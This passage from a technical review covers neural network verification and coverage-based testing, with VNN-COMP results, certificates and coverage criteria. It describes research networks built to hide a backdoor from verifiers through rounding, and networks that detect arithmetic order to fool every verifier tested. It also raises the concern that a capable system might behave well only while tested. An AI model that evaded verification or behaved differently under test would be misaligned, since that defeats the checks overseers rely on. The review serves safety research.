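Ordinary classifiers correctly label more than 95% of images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. The network certified against perturbations of 8/255, which most people would barely notice, misclassifies more than 40% of the unperturbed images. No authority would accept that error rate in a safety function, however good the proofs are. Faster verifiers would close only the part of the gap caused by timeouts. The rest comes from networks that are inaccurate, or accurate but not robust.

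### More memory and less repeated work

α,β-CROWN has to fit the network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds into the memory of one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of spreading the load over two processors. Splitting both the weights and the calculation halved peak memory, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor, for a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. The price is the loss of precision in deeper networks described earlier.

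Their alternative splits only the storage. Each processor keeps half the weights, and the two reassemble each layer just before using it. The bounds are identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on wide networks. With this method they completed a proof for one of the competition's larger CIFAR-100 networks. They also found that once branching starts, the adjustable slopes that α-CROWN keeps for each neuron take up more memory than the weights, and splitting the weights does not reduce the memory used by the slopes.

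Other work saves time by reusing results. Developers often run a verifier on a series of similar queries, for example to find the largest distance at which an image keeps its label. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store every combination of on and off neurons that the verifier has ruled out. If no counterexample in a region has that combination, none in a smaller region inside it does either. For the small network, a verifier that has ruled out counterexamples with q on at distance 0.11 need not check that case again at 0.05. Reusing the stored combinations made Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, up to 1.9 times as fast.

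These savings are useful but only constant-factor. In the worst case, a verifier that is twice as fast can handle only one more undecided neuron in the same time.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers are the networks behind today's language models. Their attention layers use the input to compute how much weight each part of it gets when the network processes another part. A verifier must therefore bound products in which both factors vary with the input, which is harder than bounding a ReLU.

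The transformers in the competition are small, with two or three layers of three attention heads each, and they classify about 60% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly. The designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, and Vibecheck proved 111.

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200. Nothing in the competition confirms this result, which would be a remarkable advance. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with counterexamples and warned, as Ladner and colleagues report, that the set may therefore not expose unsound verifiers. ACT proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 properties, against 127 for α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded ten incorrect results against it on other benchmarks. Until someone independently checks the 77 extra proofs,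 123 is the figure to rely on.

In safeNLP, a transformer language model turns each sentence into a vector, which is reduced to 30 numbers. The verifier checks only the small classifier that uses this vector to decide, for instance, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The classifier must give the right label everywhere in a box around the vectors of reworded sentences. Because the proof doesn't cover the language model, a new rewording could produce a vector outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

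*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies certification to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and word fragments). It tries to show that the model's next token stays the same when the input changes slightly. The method uses the network's derivatives to estimate how much the outputs can change, then widens the estimate by a safety factor. At a perturbation of 0.002, it certified 54% of 50 samples with a factor of 1.5, but random sampling and targeted attacks found false claims at that setting. With a factor of 2, they found none in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the certified share on GPT-2 fell to 40%.

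This is closer to testing than to proof as defined earlier, because nothing guarantees that a factor of 2 is large enough for the next sample. Replacing one word with another also moves the input much further than 0.002.

Deployed language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, thousands of times as many as GPT-2. Even if a verifier could handle a model that large, the property it proved would cover only one token. A harmful answer has many tokens, and nobody has inequalities that describe which answers are harmful.

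### Rounding errors

The definition of soundness in the previous section assumed exact arithmetic, but computers round. A standard 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. If a neuron adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 in that order, the result is 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, the result is 1. The verifier and the deployed network can therefore compute different outputs from the same weights and input.

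Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to attack ordinary trained networks. They adjusted an image's brightness until a complete verifier only just declared the network robust around it. They then searched near the point where the verifier's margin was smallest and found images inside the "verified" region that the real network labelled differently.

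Their attack needs an input whose worst margin is close to zero. In the small network the worst margin at distance d is 35 − 310d, so at distance 0.1129 it is only 0.001, and a rounding error of that size could reverse the verdict. At distance 0.11 the margin is 0.9, which is too large for rounding to matter. A developer can protect an honestly trained network by accepting a proof only if the margin exceeds the largest possible rounding error, which must first be calculated.

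This doesn't work as easily against a dishonest supplier. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) deliberately built networks that combine very large and very small numbers, as in the sum above. The verifier's arithmetic lost the small number, so it missed a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the network's answer when a chosen trigger appears, and the network passed verification. Making tiny random changes to the weights defeats this trick, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others exist.

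Rounding complicates refutation too. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another supplied an accepted counterexample to it. Since 2026, the counterexample's input must lie exactly within the specified input region. If its output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise a rival that reported a proof.

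### Bugs that no rival notices

A verifier is a large program and can be wrong. Catching its mistakes requires hard problems with known answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, trained networks to contain counterexamples that the usual attacks don't find. A verifier that reports a proof on such an instance is wrong, even if no other tool can find the counterexample. The researchers found bugs in well-established verifiers this way.

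The 2026 competition included a version of this benchmark with 60 instances. α,β-CROWN produced 14 proofs and 45 valid counterexamples, and received one penalty. Vibecheck produced 14 proofs and 39 counterexamples with no penalty. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received eight penalties.

The organisers count missing or invalid counterexamples together with false proofs as penalties, so a tool's penalty total doesn't show how many false proofs it produced. Agate had the most penalties, 955, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and the older tool nnenum 58, nearly all of them on safeNLP. A false proof is far more dangerous to a certifying authority than a badly written counterexample, so it would help if the organisers reported them separately.

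The competition also counts some results as proofs when they are not. SobolBox samples the inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound, but the competition gave it full credit for 204 of them, including 115 on ACAS Xu. NNV and n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, include a sampling mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

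Errors can also arise before verification starts. The first version of the competition's language for specifying properties had no standard parser, and the tools differed in which syntax they accepted. A new version in 2026 has a formal grammar and shared parsers, so a tool is less likely to prove a different property from the one the developer wrote.

### The network that runs is not the network in the proof

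A verifier that has no bugs and accounts for all its own rounding gives correct bounds on the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network also rounds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call the usual guarantee "theoretical soundness" and distinguish it from "practical soundness", which would cover the output the deployed program computes. They prove that interval methods with careful rounding can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

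The order in which a program adds numbers can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once, and on some systems it varies from run to run. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their output accordingly. These networks fooled every verifier the team tested. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a detector by accident. The result matters most when a manufacturer buys a trained network from someone else, or when a network operates so close to a decision boundary that small numerical differences can change its output.

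Engineers also change the weights, storing them with fewer digits to save memory. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) extend the NNV tool to prove that a network's label for an image stays the same under any change to the weights up to a given size. They tested it on a digit classifier with five hidden layers, changing one layer at a time. With changes of up to 0.2% of the layer's weight range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage, the tool verified 69 of 100 images, while a rival method verified 13. For the remaining images the answer is unknown. The method doesn't yet model the integer arithmetic that many small devices use to run such networks, so its proofs cover rounding in the stored weights but not in the calculation.

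### Proofs that someone else can check

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true value always stays between them. PyRAT's developers say it does this on CPUs, but they don't make the same claim for GPUs, which the fastest verifiers depend on. Rounding outward also loosens the bounds slightly at every step.

A different remedy lets the verifier make mistakes, provided that it hands over evidence that a simpler program can check. In the small network at distance 0.11, x₁ is at most 0.11 and x₂ is at least 0.89. The verifier splits on neuron q and gives two multipliers for each case:

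- With q off, the margin is −20x₁ + 5x₂. Multiplying the limits by 20 and 5 shows that it is at least −2.2 + 4.45 = 2.25.
- With q on, the margin is −275x₁ + 35x₂. The multipliers 275 and 35 show that it is at least −30.25 + 31.15 = 0.9.

Both numbers are positive, so no counterexample exists. A complete certificate also needs multipliers to show that the other five neurons can't change state. The checker only multiplies, adds and compares, and it can use exact fractions. It doesn't need information about how the verifier chose its splits.

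Isac, Barrett and colleagues added such certificates to Marabou (*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, 2022). On the ACAS Xu networks, Marabou produced them in almost all cases with little extra time. The program that checks the certificates might also have a bug, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker in a language that can also be used to prove the checker correct (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, 2024).

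Certificates take more computation as the problem grows, because each case at the end of a branch in the search tree needs its own list of multipliers. There can be thousands of cases, and exact fractions are much slower to work with than rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory certificates for proofs as a longer-term goal, so the leading tools still compete without them. Certificates are the best available protection against bugs in verifiers, and an authority could reasonably ask for them today for small networks. They do not close the gap that Szász and colleagues describe, because the checker confirms a statement about exact arithmetic.

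### The dispute over proof for advanced AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to extend proof well beyond image classifiers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that developers of a powerful AI system should supply a mathematical model of the world the system acts on, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in that model. The certificate could also give an upper limit on the probability of harm. Their main argument is that testing can't cover situations nobody thought to test, and that a capable system might behave well only while it is being tested.

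Under Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, an unverified model could propose a plan or write a controller, and the verifier would check only that output, which may be much simpler than the model. This doesn't require a proof about every weight of a language model, so the small scale of transformer verification is a weaker objection to the proposal than it seems.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, criticizes the model of the world that a proof relies on. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to reality only as far as the model is accurate. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a model of the human body that biologists can't build. It is also hard to measure the starting conditions precisely enough, and Dickson doesn't expect AI to solve either problem soon. Supporters can reply that a model may be deliberately pessimistic,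 including everything that could happen rather than predicting what will. This works when the system can still do something useful under such a model, as with a robot behind a fence. For a system that talks to millions of people, a model that includes everything they might do in response would probably rule out every answer.

A benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 tests whether a neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable. The designers combined the controller with a second small network that they had trained to imitate the drone's physics. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, 68 of them with proofs. So a proof about a system and its surroundings is possible when the surroundings can be described by six numbers. But the proofs apply to the imitation network, and someone still has to show how far it differs from a real drone in wind.

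For advanced AI, the proposal remains a research programme. Dalrymple and colleagues present no working certificate for a general-purpose system, and Dickson's objections don't show that a certificate is impossible in narrower settings. Supporters also expect AI to do much of the proof work. Vibecheck's second place is some evidence for this, but it concerns the verifier, the least disputed of the proposal's three parts.

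## How coverage criteria measure a test suite

A developer who can't prove a property has to test for it, and then has to argue that the tests were varied enough. In ordinary software, engineers support that argument by measuring how much of the program their tests have exercised. A coverage criterion defines what they count. It lists test objectives, such as running a particular line of code, and scores a test suite by the share it meets:

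coverage = number of objectives that at least one test case meets ÷ total number of objectives

A test case is usually one input, but some criteria need a pair. Huang and colleagues use the same formula for networks, so most of the criteria below differ only in their objectives.

### Coverage in aviation software

Statement coverage has one objective for each statement in the program. It is a weak criterion when the program makes a choice. Huang and colleagues use this decision as an example:

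((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4)

Here a, b and c are program variables, not neurons of the small network. Suppose the program carries out some action whenever the decision is true. One test that makes the decision true runs every statement, but the tester never sees what the program does when the decision should be false.

Decision coverage therefore requires at least one test for each outcome, and condition coverage requires each of the three conditions to be true in one test and false in another. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For every condition, the suite must contain two tests with different outcomes in which only that condition differs. Four tests are enough for this decision:

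| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 isolate the first condition, tests 3 and 4 the second, and tests 1 and 4 the third. Tests 1 and 2 alone achieve full decision and condition coverage. But if the programmer had typed b ≠ 0 instead of b = 0, both would still pass, whereas tests 3 and 4 would expose the mistake. Trying all eight combinations would expose it too, but the number of combinations doubles with each added condition. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, while MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests.

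DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, matches the coverage criterion to the severity of a failure. It requires statement coverage where a failure would be major, adds decision coverage where it would be hazardous, and adds MC/DC where it would be catastrophic. Engineers first write tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests ran. If some code never ran, they have to explain why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the code may have no purpose. A high score doesn't show that the program is correct, but engineers can find the cause of each gap in coverage.

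### Neuron coverage

Almost any input runs all of a network's code, so *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage instead of code coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0, on at least one test. In most of the systems tested, a single random input activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

Huang and colleagues use a slightly different rule. They count a neuron as covered if the ReLU leaves its sum unchanged, so a sum of exactly zero also counts. The difference affects the small network, as these sums for two tests show:

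| Test | a | b | c | p | q | r | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 8 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | −1 | 8 | 12 | −4 | 1 |

We assume both labels are correct, so both tests pass. By the review's rule, the two tests cover 6 of 6 hidden neurons. If activation must exceed zero, they cover 5 of 6, and no further test can cover neuron b, because its sum is −2x₂ and x₂ is never negative. With a threshold of 5, they cover 3 of 6. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states the activation rule.

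Whichever rule the tester uses, the suite misses the robustness failure at (0.2, 1), which neuron q causes by switching on. The test (1, 0) had already covered q, but label 1 is correct there and a large q does no harm. Neuron coverage only records whether q was on for at least one test, regardless of the input.

An example that Pei and colleagues use to motivate their criterion has the same gap. They imagine a network that distinguishes faces from cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. The network might mistake a clown for a car, because few test images contain a red nose. But a tester could cover both neurons with an ordinary face and a red car, without testing a red nose.

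### Finer measures of a neuron's output

DeepGauge, a set of criteria that Ma and colleagues published in 2018, measures both whether a neuron is on and how large its output is. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes its main criteria.

Multisection coverage divides the range between each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data into equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. Suppose q ranged from 0 to 12 in training. With four sections, the tests (0, 1) and (1, 0) reach the first and the last. The failing input (0.2, 1) gives q = 1.4, which is also in the first section, so adding it would not raise the score. With ten sections, 1.4 is in the second section, which neither test reaches, so the tester has a reason to look for an input there. But the search could just as well end at (0.1, 0.1), which gives q = 1.5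 and is far from the failing input.

Boundary coverage requires tests that push a neuron's output outside its training range. The input (1, 1) gives q = 15, which is above the assumed maximum of 12. Huang and colleagues count only outputs above the range, while Guo and colleagues also count outputs below it. No test can produce an output below the range for a ReLU neuron whose output was zero on some training input, because ReLU outputs are never negative.

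Top-m coverage counts the neurons whose output is among the m largest in their layer on at least one test. With m = 1, the two tests cover a, c, q and r, because a and c tie for first place at (0, 1). A related criterion counts the different combinations of top neurons that appear. This count has no natural maximum, so a developer can't easily say how much testing is enough.

Guo and colleagues found 89 papers on coverage-guided testing from October 2017 to April 2025. Later criteria group a layer's outputs into clusters, follow chains of active neurons through the network, or score the connections between neurons. One criterion designed for transformers measures the representations of words and the attention weights between them.

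### MC/DC for networks

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted MC/DC by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. They defined four criteria, of which sign-sign coverage is the closest to the original. Its objectives are pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, and two inputs cover a pair if

- the condition neuron is on for one input and off for the other,
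- every other neuron in the condition neuron's layer stays on or stays off, and
- the decision neuron is on for one input and off for the other.

Sun and colleagues also allow a group of neurons, which they call a feature, to take the place of a single neuron.

The small network has nine such pairs between its two hidden layers. By the review's activation rule, the tests (0, 1) and (1, 0) cover none of them, because both b and c change state. If the tester replaces (1, 0) with (1, 0.1), only c changes in the first layer. In the second layer, q switches on and r switches off, so the two tests cover the pairs c–q and c–r. No test can cover the three pairs that end in p, because p's sum, 2a + c, is never negative.

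Sun and colleagues regard a covered pair as evidence that the condition neuron independently affects the decision neuron. That is true of MC/DC in a program, where the other conditions keep the same truth values. In a network, the other neurons only have to keep the same on/off state, so their values can change a great deal. Between tests (0, 1) and (1, 0.1), neuron a rises from 1 to 4.1. That rise would have switched q on even if c had stayed at 1, so the tests don't isolate the effect of c on q. Neuron r would have stayed on without the change in c, so the tests do isolate the effect of c on r.

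The other three criteria replace one or both of the on/off changes with a large change in value. Value-sign coverage requires the condition neuron's value to change and the decision neuron to switch on or off, while no neuron in the condition neuron's layer switches. Sign-value coverage requires the condition neuron alone to switch while the decision neuron only changes in value. Value-value coverage requires both neurons to change in value. The tester decides how large a change must be. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's sum to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage. They admit that these choices were experimental.

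The failure at (0.2, 1) fits value-sign coverage well because the first layer keeps its on/off states and q switches on. But (0.5, 1) also fits, even though it is too far from (0, 1) to violate the robustness requirement.

### Surprise coverage

Surprise coverage compares test inputs with the training data. As Huang and colleagues explain, the tool records the neuron values v(xᵢ) in a chosen layer for every training input xᵢ. For a new input x, it then computes

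surprise(x) = −log(average over all i of K(v(x) − v(xᵢ)))

K is a bell-shaped function that is large when two sets of neuron values are close together and almost zero when they are far apart. The average therefore estimates how densely the training inputs surround x, and an input in a sparse area gets a high surprise. The tester divides the range of surprise values from 0 to a chosen maximum into equal buckets, and the score is the share of buckets that contain at least one test. A suite scores well if it includes both familiar and strange inputs.

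For certification, measuring surprise has an advantage over counting neurons, because inputs unlike the training data are an obvious place to look for errors. But surprising inputs can be irrelevant. A tester could fill the highest buckets with images of random noise, which may be extremely surprising but which no working camera would produce. The score also depends on the chosen maximum. If it is too low, the most surprising inputs fall beyond the last bucket and are not counted.

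### Stronger and weaker criteria

Criterion A is weaker than criterion B if every test suite that achieves full coverage under B also achieves it under A. Sun and colleagues prove that neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage. If two inputs cover a pair, the pair's decision neuron is on for one of them, so that input covers the neuron. A suite that covers every pair therefore covers every neuron that appears as a decision.

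This ordering applies only to full marks. It gives no way to compare 90% under one criterion with 95% under another.

Safety coverage is the most demanding criterion in the comparison. It comes from Wicker and colleagues, who divide the input space into boxes and require a test in each one. In the version that Huang and colleagues define, all inputs in a box have the same combination of on and off neurons. The small network has only four such combinations, apart from borderline inputs where some sum is exactly zero. Neurons a and p are always on and b is always off, so the combinations differ only in c, q and r:

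| Inputs | c | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ above 8.5x₁ | on | off | on |
| x₂ between 1.625x₁ and 8.5x₁ | on | on | on |
| x₂ between x₁ and 1.625x₁ | on | on | off |
| x₂ below x₁ | off | on | off |

The tests (0, 1) and (1, 0) cover the first and last rows. A large network has far too many combinations to test. Huang puts the number at more than 2^10,000 in the lecture slides *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, which share their title with the paper by Sun and colleagues.

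Sun and colleagues rank sign-sign coverage below safety coverage and present it as a compromise between a criterion that is too easy to meet and one that is impossible. The ranking assumes that tests can meet every objective, so it fails in the small network, where a few tests cover every on/off combination but no suite can reach full sign-sign coverage.

### Following the gradient

A tool can also use a coverage criterion to generate tests, by searching for inputs that meet the remaining objectives. DeepXplore, the tool by Pei and colleagues, does this with several networks trained for the same task. It starts from an unlabelled input x that all the networks assign to the same class c. It then picks one network F_j and one neuron n that no test has activated, and changes x step by step to increase

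(sum of the other networks' confidence in c) − λ₁ × (F_j's confidence in c) + λ₂ × (output of n)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. The first two terms push F_j towards a different answer from the other networks, and the third raises coverage. DeepXplore chooses each step by computing the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the total. When the networks disagree, it saves the input as a test.

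The disagreement serves as the test oracle. If one driving network steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong, and nobody has to label the image. But this check misses any mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues restrict the changes to ones that could occur in practice, such as darkening the whole image, covering one rectangle, or adding black specks that resemble dirt on the lens. On average, DeepXplore's inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of randomly chosen inputs.

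In the small network, one gradient step finds the failure. Suppose the suite contains only (0, 1) and the tool is trying to switch on q. The output of q stays at zero under small changes, so the tool has to increase the sum that enters q, which is 17x₁ − 2x₂ around this input. That sum rises fastest in the direction (17, −2). Adding 0.01 times this vector to the input gives (0.17, 0.98), where q is 0.93 and the outputs are 18.08 for label 1 and 5.63 for label 2. The network gives label 1 within 0.2 of (0, 1), so the test fails.

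If the suite had contained (1, 0), q would have counted as covered and the tool would not have started this search. Under the review's activation rule, the suite that finds the failure covers 5 of the 6 neurons, one fewer than the suite that misses it.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer makes many random changes to existing inputs and uses coverage to decide which results to keep. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, describe a fuzzer for image classifiers. It runs in a loop:

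1. Pick a batch of images from a pool, with priority for batches it has rarely used.
2. Alter each image at random.
3. Run the network, and record any altered image that violates the oracle as a failed test.
4. Measure the coverage of the other altered images, and add them to the pool if they raise it.

Because the pool grows, later changes build on earlier ones that reached new objectives. DeepHunter can measure coverage with any of six criteria, including neuron coverage and the DeepGauge criteria.

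The changes must leave the meaning of the image intact, because the original image's label is the only one available for checking the network's answer. DeepHunter alters contrast, brightness, blur or noise, or makes a geometric change by shifting, scaling, shearing or rotating the image. It allows only one geometric change in any chain of alterations, because several together are more likely to make the image meaningless. The other changes can alter a few pixels by any amount or many pixels by a limited amount. These limits are guesses about human perception, so someone has to look at each failed test, which may be an image that a person would also find hard to label.

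### Linear programming and concolic testing

Random changes may never meet a specific objective, such as switching one chosen neuron while leaving the rest of its layer unchanged. Sun and colleagues instead use linear programming. As in formal verification, the network becomes linear once the tool fixes which neurons are on and off. The tool keeps most of the on/off pattern from an existing test, adds the desired change as a constraint, and uses a solver to find the nearest input that satisfies all the constraints.

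Sun and colleagues tried this on ten small networks that classify digits. Sign-sign coverage was at least 98% on seven of them and between 86% and 90% on the other three, which all had five hidden layers. Linear programs become slow for networks with millions of neurons, so they wrote a gradient search for those. The search compares a new input with an existing test, then moves the input closer to the test if unwanted neurons have switched, or further away if the wanted change hasn't happened.

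Concolic testing combines concrete runs of the network with symbolic solving, in which a solver treats the input as unknown. Huang's slides describe the loop for neuron coverage:

1. Run the existing tests and list the neurons that have never been on.
2. Choose the neuron that came closest. A sum of −1 ranks ahead of a sum of −100.
3. Keep the on/off states of all earlier layers from that test, require the chosen neuron's sum to be positive, and solve for the nearest input.
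4. Check the new input against the oracle, add it to the suite and repeat.

In Huang's comparison on handwritten digits, DeepConcolic, a tool that works this way, reached about 97% to 98% neuron coverage, while DeepXplore reached 81% to 83%.

A solver can also identify objectives that are impossible to meet, whereas a fuzzer would keep searching for inputs that meet them. In the small network, the solver would report that −2x₂ > 0 has no solution for x₂ between 0 and 1, so the tester can remove b from the list.

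But higher coverage doesn't mean the tests are better at finding failures. To switch on q from (0, 1), the solver would return an input just past the point where q turns on, such as (0.106, 0.894). There q is only 0.014 and the network still gives label 2, so the test passes. Failures begin at a distance of about 0.113. The solver and the gradient step met the same objective from the same starting point, and the gradient step found the failure only because it overshot.

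Choosing the nearest inputs is still sensible, because the oracle is more reliable close to an input with a known label, and a failure there is more alarming than one further away.

### When testing becomes proof

Huang's slides equate working through all on/off combinations with formal verification. That is correct if a solver checks every input for each combination, as branch and bound does, but one test per combination is not enough. Within 0.2 of (0, 1), the small network has only two combinations, q off and q on. The tests (0, 1) and (0.106, 0.894) cover both combinations and pass, but other inputs in the region fail.

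For testing to become proof, the tester needs a limit on how much the output can change between tests. The Lipschitz constant L of an output over a region provides one. It is the largest possible ratio between the change in the output and the distance between two inputs. Suppose a tester runs one input at the centre of a box in which no coordinate differs from the centre by more than h. If the margin at the centre is m, the margin everywhere in the box is at least

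m − L × h

When this number is positive, the test at the centre proves the property for the whole box. If it is positive for every box in a region, the finite test suite proves the property for the region. Huang and colleagues make the same point about safety coverage, where testing every box amounts to an exhaustive search with a guarantee if the boxes are small enough relative to the Lipschitz constant.

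For the small network at distance 0.1 from (0, 1), a single test can be enough. The region is a square centred at (0.05, 0.95), h is 0.05, and the margin at the centre is 3.75. Throughout the region the margin equals −20x₁ + 5x₂, so L is 20 + 5 = 25 for L∞ distance. The margin is therefore at least 3.75 − 25 × 0.05 = 2.5 across the region, which proves that every point in it gets label 2.

But this proof relies on q being off everywhere in the region, which the tester learned from a verification method. Suppose the tester knows only the Lipschitz constant for the whole input square, which is 310 because the margin falls much faster where q is on. The same test then guarantees nothing, since 3.75 − 15.5 is negative. The tester has to divide the region into a 6 by 6 grid of boxes and run 36 tests.

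Thirty-six tests run quickly, but for images the number of boxes becomes enormous, as it does for a verifier that splits the range of every pixel. The tester also needs a guaranteed upper limit on L. Measuring how fast the output changes between sampled inputs gives only a lower estimate, because the output may change faster somewhere between the samples.

### Why a neuron is not a branch

Pei and colleagues compare a neuron to a program statement, because each transforms the results of earlier ones and passes them on. Huang's slides make the comparison more exact by showing a neuron as code. A loop adds up the weighted inputs, and an "if" statement copies the sum to the output when it is positive. Neuron coverage checks whether the line inside that "if" has run, so in this form it is a kind of statement coverage.

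The analogy lacks the link to requirements. If no test runs a branch in ordinary software, an engineer can trace the branch to its requirement and write the missing test. But nobody wrote the condition 3a + 6b − 5c > 0 for neuron q to meet a requirement. If no test activates q, the tester can search for an input that does, but can't say what the network should do with that input. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to extend standards such as DO-178C to networks, which lack both logical structure and a specification.

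The score can also change when the network's behaviour doesn't. Deleting neuron b from the small network would leave its output the same for every permitted input but raise strict neuron coverage from 5 of 6 to 5 of 5. If a developer retrains the network from a different random start, the neurons will respond to different things, and the same tests may get a different score although the requirements are the same. Programmers can also rewrite code without changing what it does, but each new branch still has a purpose that a reviewer can check.

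The analogy would be stronger if neurons stood for things that people can name, which is why Sun and colleagues define their criteria over features, or groups of neurons. If one group reliably detected runway edges and another detected runways, a test of how the first affects the second would have a clear meaning. But Pei and colleagues concede that a neuron doesn't always correspond to a particular object or property. Sun and colleagues also used single neurons, not groups, in their experiments on the ten digit classifiers.

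Salay and Czarnecki, whom Huang and colleagues cite, suggest that car makers could apply network criteria as they apply statement coverage and MC/DC, with stricter criteria for more dangerous functions. Stricter criteria do force developers to run more varied tests, which may be worthwhile, but using them this way would be premature. In aviation, the score is valuable because engineers must explain every gap, and a developer who reports 95% sign-sign coverage can't explain what the missing 5% means for the aircraft or the car.

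Criteria based on operating conditions avoid this problem, because people choose the objectives. In a method by Cheng and colleagues, which the review also describes, the developer lists conditions such as weather, landscape and partly hidden pedestrians. The test data must include enough examples of every combination of values for, say, any two conditions. This is feasible because ten conditions with three values each give only 405 such pairs, compared with 59,049 combinations of all ten. If the developer finds a gap, such as no pedestrians in fog, they know which images to collect, and an authority can judge whether the list of conditions is complete. Only about an eighth of the criteria that Guo and colleagues reviewed rely on inputs and outputs alone, while the rest use the network's internal values.

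## Experiments on whether coverage finds faults

A coverage score is useful evidence only if test suites that score higher leave fewer faults undetected. Whether they do is disputed even for ordinary software. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, cite a study that found no correlation between code coverage and defect detection.

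For neural networks, some researchers have asked whether a search designed to increase coverage finds more errors than one that isn't. Others have tested whether coverage correlates with the number of errors a test suite reveals or with the network's robustness.

### The early results in favour

Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 15 networks that classify digits, photographs, PDF files and Android apps or steer a car. With 2,000 starting inputs, it found between 789 and 2,000 inputs per network on which that network disagreed with others trained for the same task. But DeepXplore uses gradients to increase both disagreement and coverage, so these totals don't show which goal produced the errors.

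In a separate experiment on digits, Pei and colleagues switched the coverage term off. Three runs without it found 871, 789 and 734 disagreements, compared with 776, 680 and 658 with it. Including the term therefore reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%, while raising neuron coverage by only about one percentage point. This suggests that the gradient search, rather than the coverage term, was finding the errors.

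Pei and colleagues rightly reply that the number of errors is a poor measure, because tiny variations on one failing image can produce many failures with the same cause. They argue that the coverage term made the tests 7% to 30% more diverse. However, they measure diversity by the average L1 distance between a generated image and the image it started from, so a hundred images all darkened heavily in the same way would score well.

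Harel-Canada and colleagues describe an experiment in *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) that added adversarial examples, generated with standard attacks, to the original test set. Coverage tended to rise under most of the *DeepGauge* criteria. But adding tests can never lower these scores, and adding ordinary images might have raised them too. The experiment also started with failing inputs and measured their effect on coverage, so it doesn't show whether raising coverage leads to failing inputs, which is what a tester needs to know.

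Xie and colleagues ran their fuzzer, DeepHunter, for 24 hours on each of seven image classifiers with each of six coverage criteria. The table gives average coverage and the total number of distinct failing tests across the seven networks. Upper-boundary coverage counts only outputs above a neuron's training range, and bottom-m coverage counts the least active neurons in each layer.

| Criterion that guided the fuzzer | Coverage at the start | Coverage at the end | Failing tests |
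|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 28.3% | 33.9% | 19,500 |
| Multisection | 28.8% | 75.8% | 34,600 |
| Boundary | 0.4% | 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Upper boundary | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49,400 |
| Top-m | 41.4% | 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Bottom-m | 28.2% | 32.2% | 54,200 |

The choice of criterion clearly affects the search. On one network, neuron coverage stopped rising after 24 batches, and the fuzzer, which kept making single changes to the same old images, found no failures. But a larger gain in coverage didn't mean that the fuzzer found more failures. Multisection coverage rose by 47 points and bottom-m coverage by only four, but the bottom-m runs found over 50% more failures. Xie and colleagues compared the criteria only with one another in these experiments, so the results can't show that any of them works better than random changes.

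### Coverage or attack?

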